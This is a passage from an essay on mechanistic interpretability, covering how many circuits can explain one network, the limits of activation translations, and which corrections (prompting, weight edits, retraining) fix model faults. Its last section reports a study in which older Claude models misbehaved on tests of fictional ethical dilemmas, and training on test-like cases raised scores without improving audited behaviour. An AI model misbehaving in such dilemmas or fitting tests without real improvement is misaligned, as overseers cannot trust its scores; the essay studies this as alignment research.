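This is underdetermination again, because many algorithms fit one network. The totals probably exaggerate the problem, since many of the circuits may differ by only a connection or two. Exclusive or also has only four possible inputs, so a false account has few chances to fail. The totals fell when a network had to learn up to four tasks at once, much as extra views of moving dots rule out shapes that fit a single view. Modular addition, with its 12,769 sums and exact numerical predictions, should allow far fewer rival accounts. But size alone doesn't remove them. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

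Translating activations into the steps of an algorithm raises a further difficulty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. They demonstrated this with language models whose weights were still random, using the task of working out who receives something, as in "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to …". With a flexible enough translation, swapping activations between sentences changed the models' outputs as the algorithm predicted 100 per cent of the time. Since the models had learned nothing, the structure that the researchers appeared to find came from the translation.

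Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only *linear* translations, which take weighted sums of activations. This requires assuming that networks store information in this simple form, and some evidence suggests that networks do not always do so. In effect, the researchers are like a visual system that favours rigid objects, because they use an assumption about what is usual to choose among interpretations that the data alone cannot separate. Sutter and colleagues give the assumption some support, since they found that simpler translations were enough for a perfect match as training progressed.

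Some accounts of a network that seem to be rivals are compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the level of detail, so one network can have several correct ones. A complete diagram of a circuit is always a correct interpretation of it, though not a helpful one. Méloux and colleagues add that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use whichever account works. But to settle whether a network uses a stored principle, we may need to know which account is right, because one account of a circuit may include a step that represents the principle while another, equally successful account does not.

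### Where the old dispute transfers badly

Memory and wiring are separate in the vending machine and the coin sorter, but a neural network's weights serve as both. Training adjusts the weights by the same procedure whether it teaches the network a fact or changes how it processes pictures. The first layer of the addition network can be described as either a stored table or a set of connections. It is more useful to ask whether the network produces an activation that stands for the principle and that later layers depend on than to ask which description is right. The addition network produces such activations for the positions of numbers, but not for the rule that numbers start again after 112.

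Training also differs from evolution in that it builds in anything that reduces error, whether it is the usual direction of light or the city where the Space Needle stands. So a researcher cannot argue, as Pylyshyn did for vision, that only general principles of optics are likely to be wired in. Two networks trained on the same task may also work differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews findings that different training settings lead to different circuits for modular addition, though it proposes that one abstract algorithm describes them all.

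On the other hand, researchers can record every weight, activation and adjustment while a network trains, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They can also repeat the training with different data, whereas they can't repeat human evolution under different conditions. Han and colleagues, for example, changed how often light came from above.

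The biggest difference is in how the two kinds of system receive new information. When an observer learns that a screen is flat, the fact reaches her by a different route from the moving dots. A language model receives the problem and any advice about it in the same prompt, and the advice may change the procedure it uses. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested how well three models added numbers of various lengths. The accuracy of two followed a simple formula, but Gemini Pro's errors were erratic, perhaps because it used different methods for different lengths. A new prompt then made the models split the numbers into digits and follow fixed steps, without mentioning the word "addition". All three now fitted the formula. If that explanation is correct, a few sentences replaced Gemini Pro's procedure without changing its weights. A language model's response to new information therefore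 reveals less about what it has stored than a person's response reveals about her visual system, because the prompt may only have changed which of several procedures the model used.

The image encoder of a vision-language model is a partial exception. If it processes the picture before any text comes in, no statement in the prompt can affect it. Researchers can see this from the design, without testing the model on an illusion. But the encoder's isolation doesn't show whether it represents the principles it follows.

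### Predicting which corrections will work

An engineer who wants to correct a model can add information to the prompt, edit the model's weights in one place or train it further. An account of the mechanism should predict which of these will work and how many of the model's other answers each will change.

The predictions for the addition network are precise. Its output layer depends on ten quantities, a cosine and a sine for each of five circles. The scoring formula implies that a small edit, turning the position on every circle one step further, would raise all 12,769 answers by one. Changing only the answer to 57 + 20 would be harder, since the circuit treats all sums alike and an engineer would have to add an exception. Making the numbers start again after 108 would require new positions for nearly all of them, so retraining the network would be easier. Telling the network about a change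 would have no effect because it accepts only numbers.

Larger models call for rougher predictions.

| Source of the fault | Telling the model | One edit | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism behind many answers | Works if the prompt can override it | Should change the whole family | Should spread from a few examples to the family |
| Many narrow rules | May bring a different procedure into use | Should change only what one rule covers | Needs examples of many kinds |
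| An image encoder that receives no text | Can change what the model reports, but not what the encoder produces | Works if one component is responsible | Must reach the encoder or the layers that interpret it |

Existing results fit parts of this table. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that better arithmetic will require changes to training or design, not just adjustments to activations afterwards, as one would expect if the errors come from many rules. Arnold and Gröbner, however, removed BEiT's tendency to fill in notches by weakening one component. A correction can also spread too far, as when Sun and colleagues' instruction to GPT-5 spoiled its answers on the original illusions. And one mechanism may cover less than an engineer hopes, since ROME's edits usually carried over to new wordings of a fact but often not to its consequences.

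It is riskier to infer a mechanism from how far a correction spreads. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. Training on cases similar to a test raised the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

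Perhaps the cases taught narrow rules, while the reasons changed one mechanism that governs many decisions. But advice and explanations probably cover a wider range of situations than variations on a single test do, so they could have adjusted many separate mechanisms at once. Either change would produce the same scores. To find out which occurred, researchers could look for a single component that they can switch off to bring back the misbehaviour on every test without affecting unrelated abilities. If each test depended on a different component, the training would have had broad effects without giving the model a single principle.
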